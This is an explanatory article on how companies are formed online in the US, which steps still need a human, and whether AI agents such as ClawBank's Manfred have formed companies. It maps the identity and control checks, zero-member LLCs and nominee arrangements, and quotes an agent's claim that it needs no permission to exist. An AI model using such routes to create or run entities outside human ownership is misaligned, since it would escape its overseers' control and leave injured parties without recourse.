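# Company formation services and legal entities controlled by software agents

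## What is a legal entity, and what does it let its controller do?

A legal entity is an organisation that the law treats as a person, separate from the humans who own or run it. A company, the most familiar kind, can own a warehouse, sign a lease, hire staff and bring a lawsuit, all in its own name, and it can outlast its founders. In the United States and many other countries, a customer can create a company online, often through a formation service, which files the necessary papers for a fee. Much of that work is filling in forms, which software can do. This raises the question of how far an AI agent, software that pursues a goal by taking actions on its own, could form a company, run one, or end up controlling one that no human owns.

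### Legal persons

*Ensuring AI-run businesses follow the law* (Gervais and Nay, 2023) divides legal persons into natural persons, who are human beings, and artificial persons, such as corporations and nonprofit organisations, which the law creates. Only a natural or artificial person can sign a contract or file a lawsuit.

In *Autonomous Organizations*, the legal scholar Shawn Bayern uses legal personhood to mean the basic capabilities of private law: to make contracts, own property, sue, answer a lawsuit, employ others or work for them. Whether a corporation also has freedom of speech is a separate question. On Bayern's formal definition, a legal person is anything to which the law can ascribe at least one legal relation, such as a right, a duty or a power, and different persons can hold different collections of these. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which reviews the law and recommends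 reforms, similarly describes legal personality in *AI and the Law* (2025) as a bundle of rights and obligations. A corporation's bundle differs from a human being's, and some legal systems have given a form of personality to temples in India and to a river in New Zealand. Something without a mind can therefore be a legal person if a legal system grants it that status.

The two kinds of company that matter most here are the corporation and the limited liability company, or LLC. In a corporation, shareholders own the company and elect a board of directors, which appoints officers to run it from day to day. An LLC is a more flexible American form. Its owners are called members, whoever runs it is called its manager, and the same person can be both. Its internal rules come mostly from a contract called the operating agreement, which is usually not on the public record.

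Delaware gives an LLC wide freedom to set its own rules. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, the company may pursue any lawful activity except banking. Its operating agreement may be written, oral or implied, and many of the Act's rules are defaults that the agreement can override. This freedom is a large part of why Bayern, like Gervais and Nay, turns to the LLC when considering how software might take part in the legal system.

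### What changes when a shop becomes an LLC

Suppose Ruth sells refurbished film cameras through a website and keeps them in a rented workshop. If she has no company, the business is not legally separate from her. She owns the cameras, she is the workshop's tenant, and a customer whose hand is burnt by a faulty battery charger she sold would sue her. If the customer wins, Ruth could lose her savings as well as the cameras.

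Suppose Ruth forms a Delaware LLC by filing a short certificate with the state. Under the Delaware Code, the company is a "separate legal entity" from that moment until somebody cancels the certificate.

Once Ruth transfers her stock of cameras to the LLC, it no longer belongs to her. Under the Delaware Code, a member has no interest in any specific item of company property. Ruth instead owns a share of the company's profits and losses, with a right to receive her share of whatever it pays out to its members. This protects Ruth and the business from each other's creditors. If a creditor wins a judgment against Ruth over a personal debt, the creditor can obtain a charging order, which diverts to the creditor any payments the LLC would have made to her, but the creditor cannot take the cameras.

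Ruth signs the lease on the LLC's behalf, so the LLC is the tenant and any claim for unpaid rent is against the company. If the company is a month old and has little in the bank, the landlord may well ask for more than a claim against it. The law allows a member to agree to be personally liable for some or all of the company's debts. If Ruth signs such a guarantee, she gives up, for this one contract, most of the protection she formed the company to get.

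The burnt customer can now sue the LLC over the charger it sold. Under the Delaware Code's limited liability rule, the company's debts are its own, whether they arise from a contract, an injury or anything else, and no member or manager owes them "solely by reason of" holding that position. The word "solely" means that members and managers can still be liable for their own conduct. If Ruth rewired the charger badly, the customer can try to sue her for carelessness, and being a member of the LLC doesn't protect her. Courts also sometimes make owners pay a company's debts, which lawyers call veil piercing, typically where the owners have abused the company's separateness.

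How much the customer recovers depends on what the LLC has. Delaware allows a sole member to join without contributing anything, so an LLC can be valid and have no assets. A judgment against such a company is worth very little unless it has insurance or the customer can recover from somebody behind it. Limited liability lets people pool money in a venture without risking everything they own, but it moves part of the risk onto those who deal with the company. *AI and the Law* notes that some writers call limited liability a "privilege", and that an English company must in return register with the state, disclose its directors and the people with significant control over it, and file annual accounts.

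### Owning, managing and acting for a company

While Ruth works alone, she owns the shop, manages it and does its business. The difference between these roles starts to matter as soon as anyone else joins, because different people can then hold them.

Owning the company entitles Ruth to its profits but doesn't necessarily let her make its decisions. Under the Delaware Code, the members manage the company by default, in proportion to their shares of the profits, so anyone with more than half decides. The operating agreement can instead give that power to a manager, who need not own any part of the company. Ruth could then receive all the profit and have no say in which cameras the shop buys.

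Acting for a company is a third role, and every company needs someone to fill it because a company can act only through others. The people who sign its contracts and talk to its customers are its agents in law, which means they have authority to act for the company, their principal, in ways that bind it. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, drawn from a standard summary of American agency law, describes two main sources of that authority. Actual authority depends on what the agent in law reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has communicated. Apparent authority depends on what the other party reasonably believes, as long as that belief traces back to something the principal did.

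Suppose the LLC employs Sam, and Ruth privately tells him never to spend more than $500. She also introduces him to a supplier as the shop's head of purchasing. If Sam orders $2,000 worth of lenses, he has no actual authority to do so, but the LLC probably has to pay because the supplier relied on the title Ruth gave him. If Sam injures someone while making a delivery, the LLC is also liable as his employer.

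The person who controls a company may hold none of these roles. A nominee is a person or firm that appears as director, manager or owner but follows someone else's instructions, as Ruth's cousin would if he signed as manager and did whatever she told him. The beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns or controls the company, even through a chain of other companies. A shell company has no substantial business or assets of its own. It can be lawful, as Ruth's LLC was before the first camera was installed. Every Delaware LLC also needs a registered agent, a person or firm with an address in the state that accepts lawsuits and official mail for it. The registered agent doesn't need to know what the business does and ordinarily makes no decisions for it.

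### Where software stands

An AI agent is not a legal person. It cannot own Ruth's cameras or be the tenant of her workshop. Nobody can sue or prosecute it either, as the Law Commission explained in a passage quoted in Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025). Saudi Arabia announced "citizenship" for the robot Sophia in 2017, and a district of Tokyo gave an AI system "residency" the same year, but some commentators considered both to be publicity exercises.

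In law, an agent is a person, who can hold rights and owe duties. A computer program can do neither, so the traditional view in agency law is that it is an instrument of whoever uses it, however many decisions it makes. An AI agent is therefore neither an agent nor a principal in the legal sense. Even the entrepreneur Andrew D'Souza (2026), who argues in *Principals* that the economy needs AI systems that can take responsibility under their own names, concedes that no AI is a principal yet.

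An AI agent's actions are ordinarily attributed to the person or company that uses it. The best-known example is a dispute between Jake Moffatt and Air Canada over less than a thousand Canadian dollars. In November 2022, on the day Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within a week, but never received it, although an Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

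Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers said this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that it made no difference whether information came from the chatbot or a static page. Moffatt also had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure its statements were accurate. He ordered it to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest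 and fees.

The decision is a good illustration but a weak precedent. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, where nobody seriously argued that the chatbot was a person. The phrase about a separate entity is Rivers's reading of a defence that the airline never explained. The decision also rests on a finding of carelessness, so it leaves open the harder case in which a business takes every reasonable precaution and its software still does something harmful.

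In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, addressed that question in a legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the statement's view is that the developer or deployer of an AI system would be highly likely to be liable for what it does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Where nobody is at fault and no special rule on defective products applies, the victim bears the loss. The statement is not binding law, but it shares the premise of Moffatt's case that the system itself cannot be liable, so liability has to fall on people and companies or on nobody.

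California has put part of this into statute. Under Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The defendant can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable, so a victim may still go uncompensated.

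If Ruth's LLC uses an AI agent to answer customers, the LLC is the user and is legally responsible for the agent's answers under the rule of attribution. A wrong answer about refunds creates a debt of the LLC, and limited liability ordinarily restricts the claim to the LLC unless the customer can show that Ruth or the software's developer was personally at fault. The customer may therefore go unpaid if the LLC has no money.

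### Three situations to keep apart

A headline about an AI that "has its own company" could describe very different arrangements.

In the mildest case, Ruth tells an AI agent to set up her LLC, and it completes the form, pays the fee and sends her the certificate. The agent does the clerical work, while Ruth owns and runs the company. Once the papers are in order, her legal position is much the same as if she had completed the form herself.

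In an AI-run company, Ruth still owns the LLC, but an AI agent decides which cameras to buy, what to charge and whom to hire. Delaware law lets a member or manager delegate any or all of the power to manage to other "persons", which the statute defines with a long list that includes human beings, trusts, governments and nominees, but not software. It is therefore probably safer to say that Ruth, or the LLC, manages the shop using a tool, though whether every contract made that way is binding depends on the rules for automated systems. Either way, a human owner collects the profits and can ordinarily switch the software off.

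In the last arrangement, Ruth has died or withdrawn, and the operating agreement directs the company to act as the software decides. This is a zero-member LLC, and it is disputed whether present law allows one to last. Delaware defines an LLC as having one or more members. Gervais and Nay observe that some states' laws permit an LLC without members, for instance after all the partners have died, and that the legislators who wrote those laws were probably not thinking of AI. Bayern argues that software could "inhabit" such a company and so gain the practical abilities of a legal person without formally being one. A donor might want this arrangement so that she could set up a fund that awards grants by algorithm and bind herself never to interfere.

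If a charger from this ownerless shop burns a customer, the customer can still sue the LLC, and a court can order it to pay damages or stop trading. But there may be no human with the power to make it comply.

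## How is a company formed online, and where is a human still required?

An American company is created when a state files a short document, and the founder has to disclose almost nothing about herself for that step. The registered agent, the IRS and the bank ask for a person's name, mostly after the filing. Creating a company is therefore much easier than creating one that can hire staff and receive money. Suppose Ruth has decided to turn her camera shop into an LLC and has told an AI agent to do as much of the work as it can.

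### Choosing a state and a name

Ruth can form her LLC in any state, whether or not she lives there. Delaware and Wyoming both attract out-of-state founders. Delaware charges $110 to form an LLC, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Division of Corporations Fee Schedule* (2026), dated 1 August 2026. Wyoming charges $100, according to the Wyoming Statutes' *Fees; annual fee* (2026).

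The yearly costs differ far more. Delaware has raised its annual tax on an LLC from $300 to $400, the first increase since 2014. The Delaware House Democrats' *Harris Introduces Legislation to Modernize Delaware's Corporate Fee Structure* (2026) describes the bill. It became law on 21 May 2026, and companies first pay the new rate on 1 June 2027, according to Capitol Services' *Delaware Fee and Annual Tax Changes*. In Wyoming, an LLC pays at least $60 with its annual report, according to *Form a Business in Wyoming* (2026), a guide from the formation service File.Business. The fee is $0.0002 per dollar of the company's assets in the state, so it exceeds the minimum only when those assets exceed $300,000.

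If Ruth's workshop is in Ohio, a Wyoming LLC will probably save her little. A company formed in one state usually has to register in any other state where it operates, as File.Business points out, and pay a second set of fees. Delaware, for example, charges $200 to register an LLC formed in another state. The choice of state matters most to a company that has no physical premises, such as one that only holds investments.

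The company next needs a name. The Delaware Code requires the name to contain "Limited Liability Company" or an abbreviation of it, and to be distinguishable from the names already on the state's records. It cannot include the word "bank" unless the company is a regulated bank or the word plainly has nothing to do with banking. The AI agent can search the state's database for free and pick an available name. Ruth could reserve the name for 120 days for $75, but she doesn't need to if she is ready to file.

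### The certificate of formation

Delaware's certificate has to state the company's name, the address of its registered office, and the name and address of its registered agent. Everything else is optional. Ruth doesn't have to name the owner or the manager, describe the business or give the address of the workshop.

One or more "authorized persons" must sign the certificate. Ruth can sign it herself or have an agent (in the legal sense) sign for her, and the Delaware Code lets her authorize the agent orally. The agent doesn't have to show the state proof of authority, and the signature can be electronic. These rules allow a formation service to sign certificates for customers it has never met.

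They also do little to stop software. If the AI agent types Ruth's name at the bottom of the form, the natural reading is that Ruth has signed using a tool. The clerk who receives the form can't tell whether Ruth or the agent typed the name. The signature counts as an oath, under penalty of perjury, that the facts in the certificate are true to the best of the signer's knowledge, but a certificate with a name and two addresses contains few facts that someone could falsify.

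The Secretary of State's office checks the document but does not investigate Ruth. Once she pays the fee, the office must file the certificate unless it finds that the document does not conform to law. If there is a mistake, the office can hold the certificate in suspension, and Ruth keeps her original filing date if she sends a corrected version within five business days after the office notifies her.

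In Delaware, an applicant can upload a signed PDF through the state's website and usually waits 10 to 15 business days, according to TRUiC (2025), a publisher of guides for new businesses. The state will process the certificate within 24 hours for an extra $50, or on the same day for $100. Two-hour service costs $500 and one-hour service $1,000. In most cases the official filing time is when the certificate arrived, so paying for faster service provides earlier proof that the company exists but does not make its formation date earlier.

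Wyoming is quicker than Delaware. LLC Cost by State (2026) reports that Wyoming processes online filings immediately, while File.Business lists one or two business days. Neither figure is official. "Formed in minutes" may well be accurate for Wyoming, but in Delaware only filling in the form takes minutes.

### The registered agent

Ruth needs a registered agent before she can file, because the certificate must name one. In Delaware the agent can be a resident of the state, a business with an office there, or the LLC itself if it has a suitable office. Most people who live elsewhere hire a firm. That firm often forms the company too, and the Delaware Division of Corporations encourages visitors to its forms page to contact one.

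The registered agent must forward any lawsuits and official letters it accepts, along with the annual tax statement, to the company. Harbor Compliance's *Comprehensive Delaware Registered Agent Services*, the provider's own account, describes how staff at an office in Dover sign for a notice, scan it and post it to the customer's online account the same day. They also contact the customer about any lawsuit. An AI agent could read the scans and pay the tax bill, but it could not take the papers from the person who delivers them.

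Delaware law requires this physical presence, so even a company with no human staff depends on someone working in an office in the state. A registered agent may not operate solely through a mail-forwarding service or a virtual office, which the statute defines as work done only over the internet or by other remote means. A firm that represents more than 50 companies must hold a Delaware business licence and keep an office in the state open during normal business hours, usually with a human officer, director or manager of the firm present.

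Delaware also requires the LLC to give its registered agent the name, business address and telephone number of a human "communications contact". This is the first step where the law requires a human connected with the company. The contact can be a member, manager, officer or employee, or someone else the company designates, so Ruth could name her bookkeeper.

Under the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Registered Agent Customer Entity Verification Requirements*, registered agents must take "reasonable steps" to verify a potential customer's identity before doing business. They must also compare the customer's name and address with the US Treasury's sanctions lists, and repeat this at least quarterly. Agents can choose how to do the checks, and the regulation expressly allows them to use software. It sets no minimum for documents and makes collecting the names of owners and managers optional,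 so an agent can comply without knowing who owns the company.

The contact rule could still end the legal existence of a company run by software, without a lawsuit, if no human is willing to be its contact. If an LLC has no current contact, its registered agent may resign after giving notice. The company then has 30 days from the filing of the resignation to appoint a replacement agent, and if it fails, Delaware cancels its certificate. The company could avoid this by paying somebody, such as a lawyer, to be the contact.

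None of this costs much. A registered agent in Wyoming costs from nothing to $150 or more, according to TRUiC's guide. Formation services charge separately for preparing and filing the papers. LLC University's *How much does an LLC cost in Delaware?* (2026) lists charges of $39 at Northwest and $149 at LegalZoom, plus the state fee. LLC University discloses that it may earn commission on the links. Through Northwest, Ruth would pay $149 to form her LLC in Delaware, including the $110 state fee but not any separate charge for a registered agent.

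### The operating agreement

Ruth's operating agreement settles who owns the company, who manages it and how to change those arrangements. She can make it before or after the state files the certificate. She doesn't send it to the state, and no official reviews it.

An AI agent can draft an LLC's entire operating agreement in a few minutes. But the law treats it as an agreement between the members, so at least one legal person, which can be another company, must be a member and assent to it. The agreement is enforceable even if the LLC has only one member, and it binds members who never sign it.

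The drawback of this freedom is that the state's record proves Ruth's LLC exists but not that she has the right to act for it. Landlords and banks will probably ask to see the operating agreement, and they have to judge for themselves whether it is genuine.

### The tax number and the "responsible party"

To hire staff, Ruth's LLC needs an EIN, the federal tax number. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issues it for free, but the application must name a responsible party. The IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025) define the responsible party as someone who "ultimately owns or controls the entity" or who has ultimate effective control over it. This person should have enough control over the company's money and assets to direct what happens to them.

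The responsible party must be a natural person unless the applicant is a government body, so it cannot be a parent company or an AI agent, even one that makes every decision about the money. As the responsible party, Ruth must normally give her Social Security number or her individual taxpayer identification number, which the IRS issues to people who need a tax number but can't get a Social Security number.

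An EIN application needs a human being, usually one with a US taxpayer number. A responsible party who has no such number and is ineligible to get one writes "foreign" or "N/A" in the box. In that case, the IRS may have little more than the foreign owner's name.

An applicant who has the responsible party's number can get an EIN within minutes through the web application described in the IRS's *Get an employer identification number*, provided the business is based mainly in the United States or its territories. Applications take about four business days by fax and about four weeks by post. Businesses based abroad can also apply by telephone. If Ruth pays Delaware's same-day fee and applies for the EIN online, she could have a company and a tax number within one working day, for $210 in government charges.

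The AI agent could probably fill in the web form if Ruth gave it her details. The service is meant for the responsible party or an authorised representative, so it is again safest to say that Ruth is applying and using the agent as a tool. If she wants someone else to receive the number, she must name an individual on the form and sign the authorisation. The IRS's *Assigning Employer Identification Numbers (EINs)* (2026), a manual for its staff, requires that signature to be handwritten.

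A nominee doesn't qualify either. The IRS's *Employer identification number* page says nominees are "not authorized to apply", and the State of Connecticut's *IRS Information* explains that a nominee has authority to act "in name only" and can never be the responsible party. A company controlled by software therefore can't meet the requirement by naming a human who has no power over its money, and giving the IRS false information can lead to penalties. If no human has that power, there seems to be no truthful way to complete the form.

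The IRS may not notice if no living person really controls a company. Since 2013 it has checked whether the responsible party for certain kinds of entity has a recorded date of death, and its web application refuses to issue an employer identification number if it finds one. The staff manual describes no test of whether a living person really controls the company. Staff request state documents to prove that the company exists only when something suggests a duplicate or a similar problem. A company must report a change of responsible party within 60 days, but the IRS relies on the company to do so.

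The daily limit on EINs is harder to get around. Since May 2012, each responsible party has been able to receive only one EIN per business day, regardless of how they apply. Delaware's formation rules contain no similar limit. An AI agent with one cooperative human could therefore file certificates for 1,000 LLCs as quickly as the state would process them, but getting an EIN for each would take about four years, or less if more humans served as responsible parties.

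An LLC with one American owner and no staff doesn't ordinarily need an EIN for federal income tax, because the IRS treats its income as the owner's. It may never have to name a responsible party in an EIN application, unless it wants to hire someone or a bank asks for an EIN.

### Addresses, mail and borrowed names

A company receives legal papers at its registered office, which need not be where it does business. Ruth can give customers the address of her workshop. If she worked from home and wanted to keep that address private, she could rent a virtual office, which provides a street address and usually someone to receive the post. Some providers also answer calls or rent out meeting rooms by the hour.

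An LLC can lawfully use a virtual office as its business address, and this is fairly common. Delaware's restriction on virtual offices applies only to how a registered agent performs its own duties. A mail-handling firm opens or forwards letters on the customer's instructions, which an AI agent could give. But US postal rules require the customer to show identification and sign a form authorising the firm to receive the mail, so a human has to take part at the start. A virtual office address also doesn't prove that the company does any work there, and a bank may well ask where the business really operates.

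A nominee manager lets Ruth give someone else's name as the company's manager. In Delaware, this does little to keep her off the public record, because the certificate doesn't list managers. Wyoming's annual report doesn't name members or managers either, according to File.Business. The service is more useful when she has to tell a landlord or a foreign register who is in charge.

The arrangement can be lawful, since Delaware allows a nominee to be a manager, but the nominee takes on a real post. By default, a manager owes the company duties of loyalty and care. The operating agreement can remove most of these duties, but not the contract's implied duty of good faith. A manager who learns that something in the certificate is false must promptly correct it. Ruth also runs a risk, because a manager can usually sign contracts that bind the company, whatever she and the nominee have agreed in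 private.

An AI agent could instruct a nominee manager as easily as Ruth could. The company would then have a human manager on paper, and could give her name to anyone who asked for one. She could be answerable for what she signed, and not having read it would be a poor defence.

### The bank account

Ruth can apply for a bank account as soon as she has her EIN. Checks may delay the application, because a new EIN can take about two weeks to become available for electronic matching. US banks must also verify the customer's identity and, in most cases, identify the people who own or control the company. An AI agent can complete the application and upload the papers, but a bank that follows these rules will want an identified human behind the account. Each bank sets its own terms, so there is no official price or waiting time.

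Most companies find it hardest to stay anonymous when they open a bank account. An LLC without one can own property and sign contracts, but it will struggle to pay rent or wages by the usual means.

### Checking identity first

Estonia checks a founder's identity before the company is formed. Its e-Residency programme gives foreigners a state-issued digital identity, which they can use to form and run an Estonian company from abroad. Under the programme's established procedure, the founder applies online, the Estonian police run a background check, and the founder then collects a smart card in person and gives fingerprints. After that, forming a company can take less than a day, because the founder signs the papers with the card, which lets the register verify who signed.

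Estonian law also requires the members of a private company's management board to be natural persons. The system ties each signature to someone the police have checked, but it doesn't prove that a human filed the papers, because an AI agent that had the card and its PIN codes could do so. Delaware's Secretary of State has no equivalent identity check and relies on registered agents to ask who their customers are.

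The table shows Ruth's position in the United States. "Software alone" means an AI agent could finish the step in practice, even where the law treats the result as the act of the person using the agent.

| Step | Cost and usual time | Software alone? | Human required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a state and name | Free to search; $75 to reserve a name in Delaware | Yes | None |
| File the certificate | Delaware: $110 and 10 to 15 business days, or one hour for $1,000 more. Wyoming: $100 and up to two business days online | Yes, in practice | A legal person must sign, but the state doesn't check who did |
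| Appoint a registered agent | Up to $150 or more | No | A contact for the company; in Delaware, also someone at the registered agent's office |
| Make an operating agreement | No state fee; minutes to draft | Drafting only | At least one member, which may be another company |
| Get an EIN | Free; minutes online, about four business days by fax or four weeks by post | Form-filling only | A responsible party who really controls the company |
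| Rent a mailing address | Varies by provider | No | A customer who signs the postal form and shows identification |
| Open a bank account | Varies by bank | Form-filling only | People whose identity the bank can verify |

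## Have AI agents already formed companies?

AI agents have already completed and filed the paperwork to form American companies, if the businesses selling this service describe their products accurately. No good public evidence shows that an AI agent has formed a company with no human behind it. Two of the services, Meow and Naïve, have published their steps, and both require a human to pass an identity check before anything reaches the state. The most famous case, an AI agent called Manfred, is harder to judge because its developer doesn't appear to have shown whose details went on the paperwork.

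### Manfred and the "zero-human company"

ClawBank is a project that gives AI agents access to bank accounts, crypto wallets and company formation. According to the news site JBizNews, it announced on X on 1 May 2026 that an AI agent called Manfred had formed a company without direct instruction, and cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio. In *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*, Griffin (2026) relays the claim that Manfred had also obtained an EIN, an FDIC-insured bank account and a crypto wallet. Justice Conder, ClawBank's developer, said in an emailed statement that as far as the company knew, this was the first time an AI agent had "autonomously initiated and completed the legal formation of its own corporation".

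The publicity made stronger claims than the statement. Redwerk's *Responsibility Gap* (2026) quotes a post on Manfred's X account: "I do not need permission to exist. I am the precedent." BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) reports that Conder called the result a "zero-human company".

That phrase could mean a company with no human staff or one with no human owner. Many ordinary LLCs have no employees, so a company with no human staff would be notable only for how much work the software does. A company with no human owner would be something like the zero-member LLC, and the reports about Manfred contain no evidence of one.

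The EIN is the best reason to think a human was involved. Redwerk, a software firm that sells audits of AI systems, writes that Manfred used the IRS's ordinary online portal and received the number in seconds. If so, the form included the name and taxpayer number of a human responsible party, even if software filled it in. The simplest explanation is that they were Conder's. BlockEden.xyz identifies Fraction Software LLC, of Kent, Ohio, as the company behind ClawBank, but doesn't say who the responsible party was. The application would show this, but ClawBank doesn't seem to have released a copy.

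Accounts of what the humans did also conflict. BlockEden.xyz writes that no human signed the founding documents or typed the answers into the IRS portal. Boorghani's *ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents* describes ClawBank's companies as having "a human only at the original filing step", but Manfred supposedly completed that step alone. Rentier Digital, a blog that gives no source for the claim, reports that Conder filled in a form and signed as the LLC's "legal guarantor". Forming an LLC doesn't ordinarily require a guarantor, so this may be a garbled description of a signature on the formation papers or the bank application. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* uses "purportedly" and "allegedly" throughout, which seems appropriate.

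It is also unclear who holds the bank account. Boorghani says it opened on the same day as the company's other paperwork, but JBizNews reports that Manfred's manifesto mentioned a bank account before Ohio had registered the company. If so, that account must have been opened in the name of a person or company other than Aineko LLC. "FDIC-insured" means only that a federal agency insures deposits at the bank, so the term doesn't show who holds the account. Zipp, a site that lists crypto tokens, says ClawBank relies on outside providers for account creation and compliance, so one of them probably checked somebody's identity.

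On this evidence, Manfred most likely fits the mildest of the three arrangements described earlier, in which software does the clerical work for a human or a human-owned company. Griffin reaches much the same view, noting that a human developer is behind ClawBank. Aineko LLC might also be an AI-run company, depending on whether it has done any business and who made the decisions.

### What ClawBank did next

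Conder told CoinDesk that Manfred was built to trade cryptocurrency and would start doing so "perhaps by the end of this month" (May). He said Manfred could already transact in more than 30 cryptocurrencies and move the proceeds to and from its bank account. By mid-June, Boorghani was listing Headless Trading, a product for running trading strategies continuously, among ClawBank's released products. The list includes no trades, profits or losses, and there seems to be no public record of Manfred's trading elsewhere.

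On 18 June, ClawBank and Shodai, a company that makes software for agreements, announced that two incorporated AI agents had negotiated and signed a contract for a logo. It was a Ricardian contract, a single agreement written both as legal prose and as code that a computer can execute. The agents settled the scope, price, deadline and terms of acceptance, signed through an ordinary e-signature service and linked the document to a program that releases payment once the buyer accepts the work.

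Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, quotes Conder as saying that the negotiation "was not a scripted demo" and that he had given the AI agents "one goal: find another legal entity, and buy or sell something". The negotiation may well have been unscripted, but both companies belonged to ClawBank's own platform and were incorporated in Ohio, so this was far from a deal between unrelated parties.

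Conder's remark also suggests a more modest reading of the claim about Manfred. If ClawBank calls a deal autonomous when a human set the goal, then forming a company "autonomously" may mean that Manfred chose the steps after someone gave it a broad aim and the tools to incorporate. That would still be a technical achievement, since software can fail on government websites in many small ways, but it would not mean that Manfred decided to form a company without being prompted.

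ClawBank also had commercial reasons to describe the event as dramatically as possible. According to Redwerk, it now sells LLC and corporation formation, with an EIN included. Zipp lists a crypto token called CLAWBANK, whose holders could gain from the attention.

### Meow: a company and a bank account in one conversation

Meow, a financial technology company, offers a much better-documented service. In April 2026 it launched business accounts that AI agents could open and operate within limits each customer could set, according to The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents*. A human still had to form the company then. Meow's *The One-Prompt Business* describes a founder who uses a conventional formation service, waits for the EIN and only then hands over to the AI agent.

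Meow added company formation on 28 May. According to its launch post, *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026), Meow offers LLCs, corporations and two kinds of partnership in any US state, followed by a bank account, a payment card and a first invoice. *Form Your LLC in Claude* (Crawford, 2026), written for Meow ten days later, describes going through the whole process with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

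Crawford connected Claude to Meow and pasted in a short prompt. Claude read Meow's instructions and asked what type of entity to form, in which state, under what name, and who the beneficial owner was. Crawford then completed an identity check on a phone through Plaid, a separate company, which collected a Social Security number, a driving licence and a selfie. Plaid sent Claude a token confirming the result, so Claude never received the personal details.

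Claude then submitted the Delaware filing and applied to the IRS for the EIN. While the EIN was pending, Claude prepared the bank application, which went in automatically once the number arrived. After the partner bank's compliance staff or systems reviewed the application, Claude returned the account number. Finally, it issued a virtual card with a $5,000 monthly limit and sent an invoice.

The walkthrough includes several human steps besides the Plaid check, which Crawford calls "the only human-touch step". Crawford supplied Claude's answers to the bank's questions about the source of funds, as well as the customer, amount and description for the invoice. The customer was a friend who had agreed in advance to receive the invoice. If Meow's account is accurate, the test shows that the paperwork can be done through a chat window, but it doesn't show whether an AI agent can find a paying customer.

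Meow's figures for speed are harder to accept. *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* (Crawford, 2026) puts the whole process at roughly 15 minutes for a straightforward Delaware LLC. Meow's *How to Bootstrap a Business Bank Account in 10 Minutes Through Cursor* claims 10 minutes and 14 seconds for a similar exercise in a different program. Delaware's fastest paid service promises a result only within an hour. Fifteen minutes is plausible for the human's share of the work, but for the whole process to finish in that time, Delaware would have to act much faster than that service promises and the bank would have to approve the account almost at once.

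Meow's accounts are legally more conventional than the marketing suggests. Meow is not a bank, and Grasshopper Bank provides the accounts. *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts*, published by the venture fund Archetype, states that the legal account holder is the human or the verified company, not the AI agent. According to Arvanaghi, an AI agent can't move money on its own by default. The customer has to switch on wires and other transfers, and can cap each payment and the daily total.

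Forming a company through Meow is therefore an example of the first arrangement, in which software does a human owner's paperwork. Meow clearly hopes customers will move on to the second and let the AI agent run the business. Crawford recommends a separate LLC for each AI agent that earns revenue, wholly owned by the operator's parent company. This makes the accounts easier to keep, and a hijacked agent can reach only the money in its own LLC.

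Crawford also recommends the arrangement because it limits liability. If Ruth had one AI agent selling cameras and another selling lenses through the same LLC, a customer whose hand was burnt by a camera could claim against the money both had earned. With two LLCs, the customer could ordinarily claim only against what the camera business had, so there would be less money to claim. Crawford gives the usual warning that a court might ignore the separation if the companies' money was mixed.

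Crawford also writes that each additional LLC takes 15 minutes. But Meow's bank application requires an EIN, so the IRS's daily limit on EINs would ordinarily keep Ruth from setting up a dozen companies with bank accounts in an afternoon. She would also have to name the beneficial owner and verify her identity each time.

### Naïve: verification first, then Doola

Naïve sells software components, such as payment cards, email and web domains, for businesses that AI agents operate. It added company formation on 2 May 2026, the day after ClawBank's announcement. In *Introducing /llc*, Dorje (2026) complains that existing formation tools "require a human founder in the loop" and leave the AI agent as "at best, an assistant". The product Dorje describes also requires a human founder, because every founder must open a link and prove their identity before the software can submit anything.

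Doola, a formation company, does the filing. According to its post on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, it also provides EINs, US addresses and access to bank accounts. Once the founders have passed the check, Naïve's system takes their details from secure storage and sends them to Doola with the company's name, state, address and line of business. An AI agent can assemble and submit the request and track its progress.

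In a later version of the product, the process also waits for a human to pay. Naïve's *Introducing /formation* sets a price of $249, which covers the state fee, the registered agent and the EIN application. The AI agent's request produces a payment page, and the AI agent can send the filing to Doola only after the human operator pays. An AI agent with a payment card might be able to complete that page too, but Naïve's instructions assign the payment to the operator.

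Naïve says an AI agent can legally form a company if a "verified human or entity Employee" is the principal behind the filing. This is the ordinary rule that a human or a company can use software to file its papers. The arrangement sounds stranger than it is because Naïve also uses "Employee" for the software worker that operates a company.

Naïve's formations are in the same category as Meow's. Like Meow, Naïve advertises possible future uses, such as forming a "fleet" of LLCs, one for each AI-run business, or a "disposable LLC for a high-risk experiment". Someone would still own each LLC, and Naïve notes that the owner of an autonomous business could sell it by transferring the membership interests.

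### Later services and official reactions

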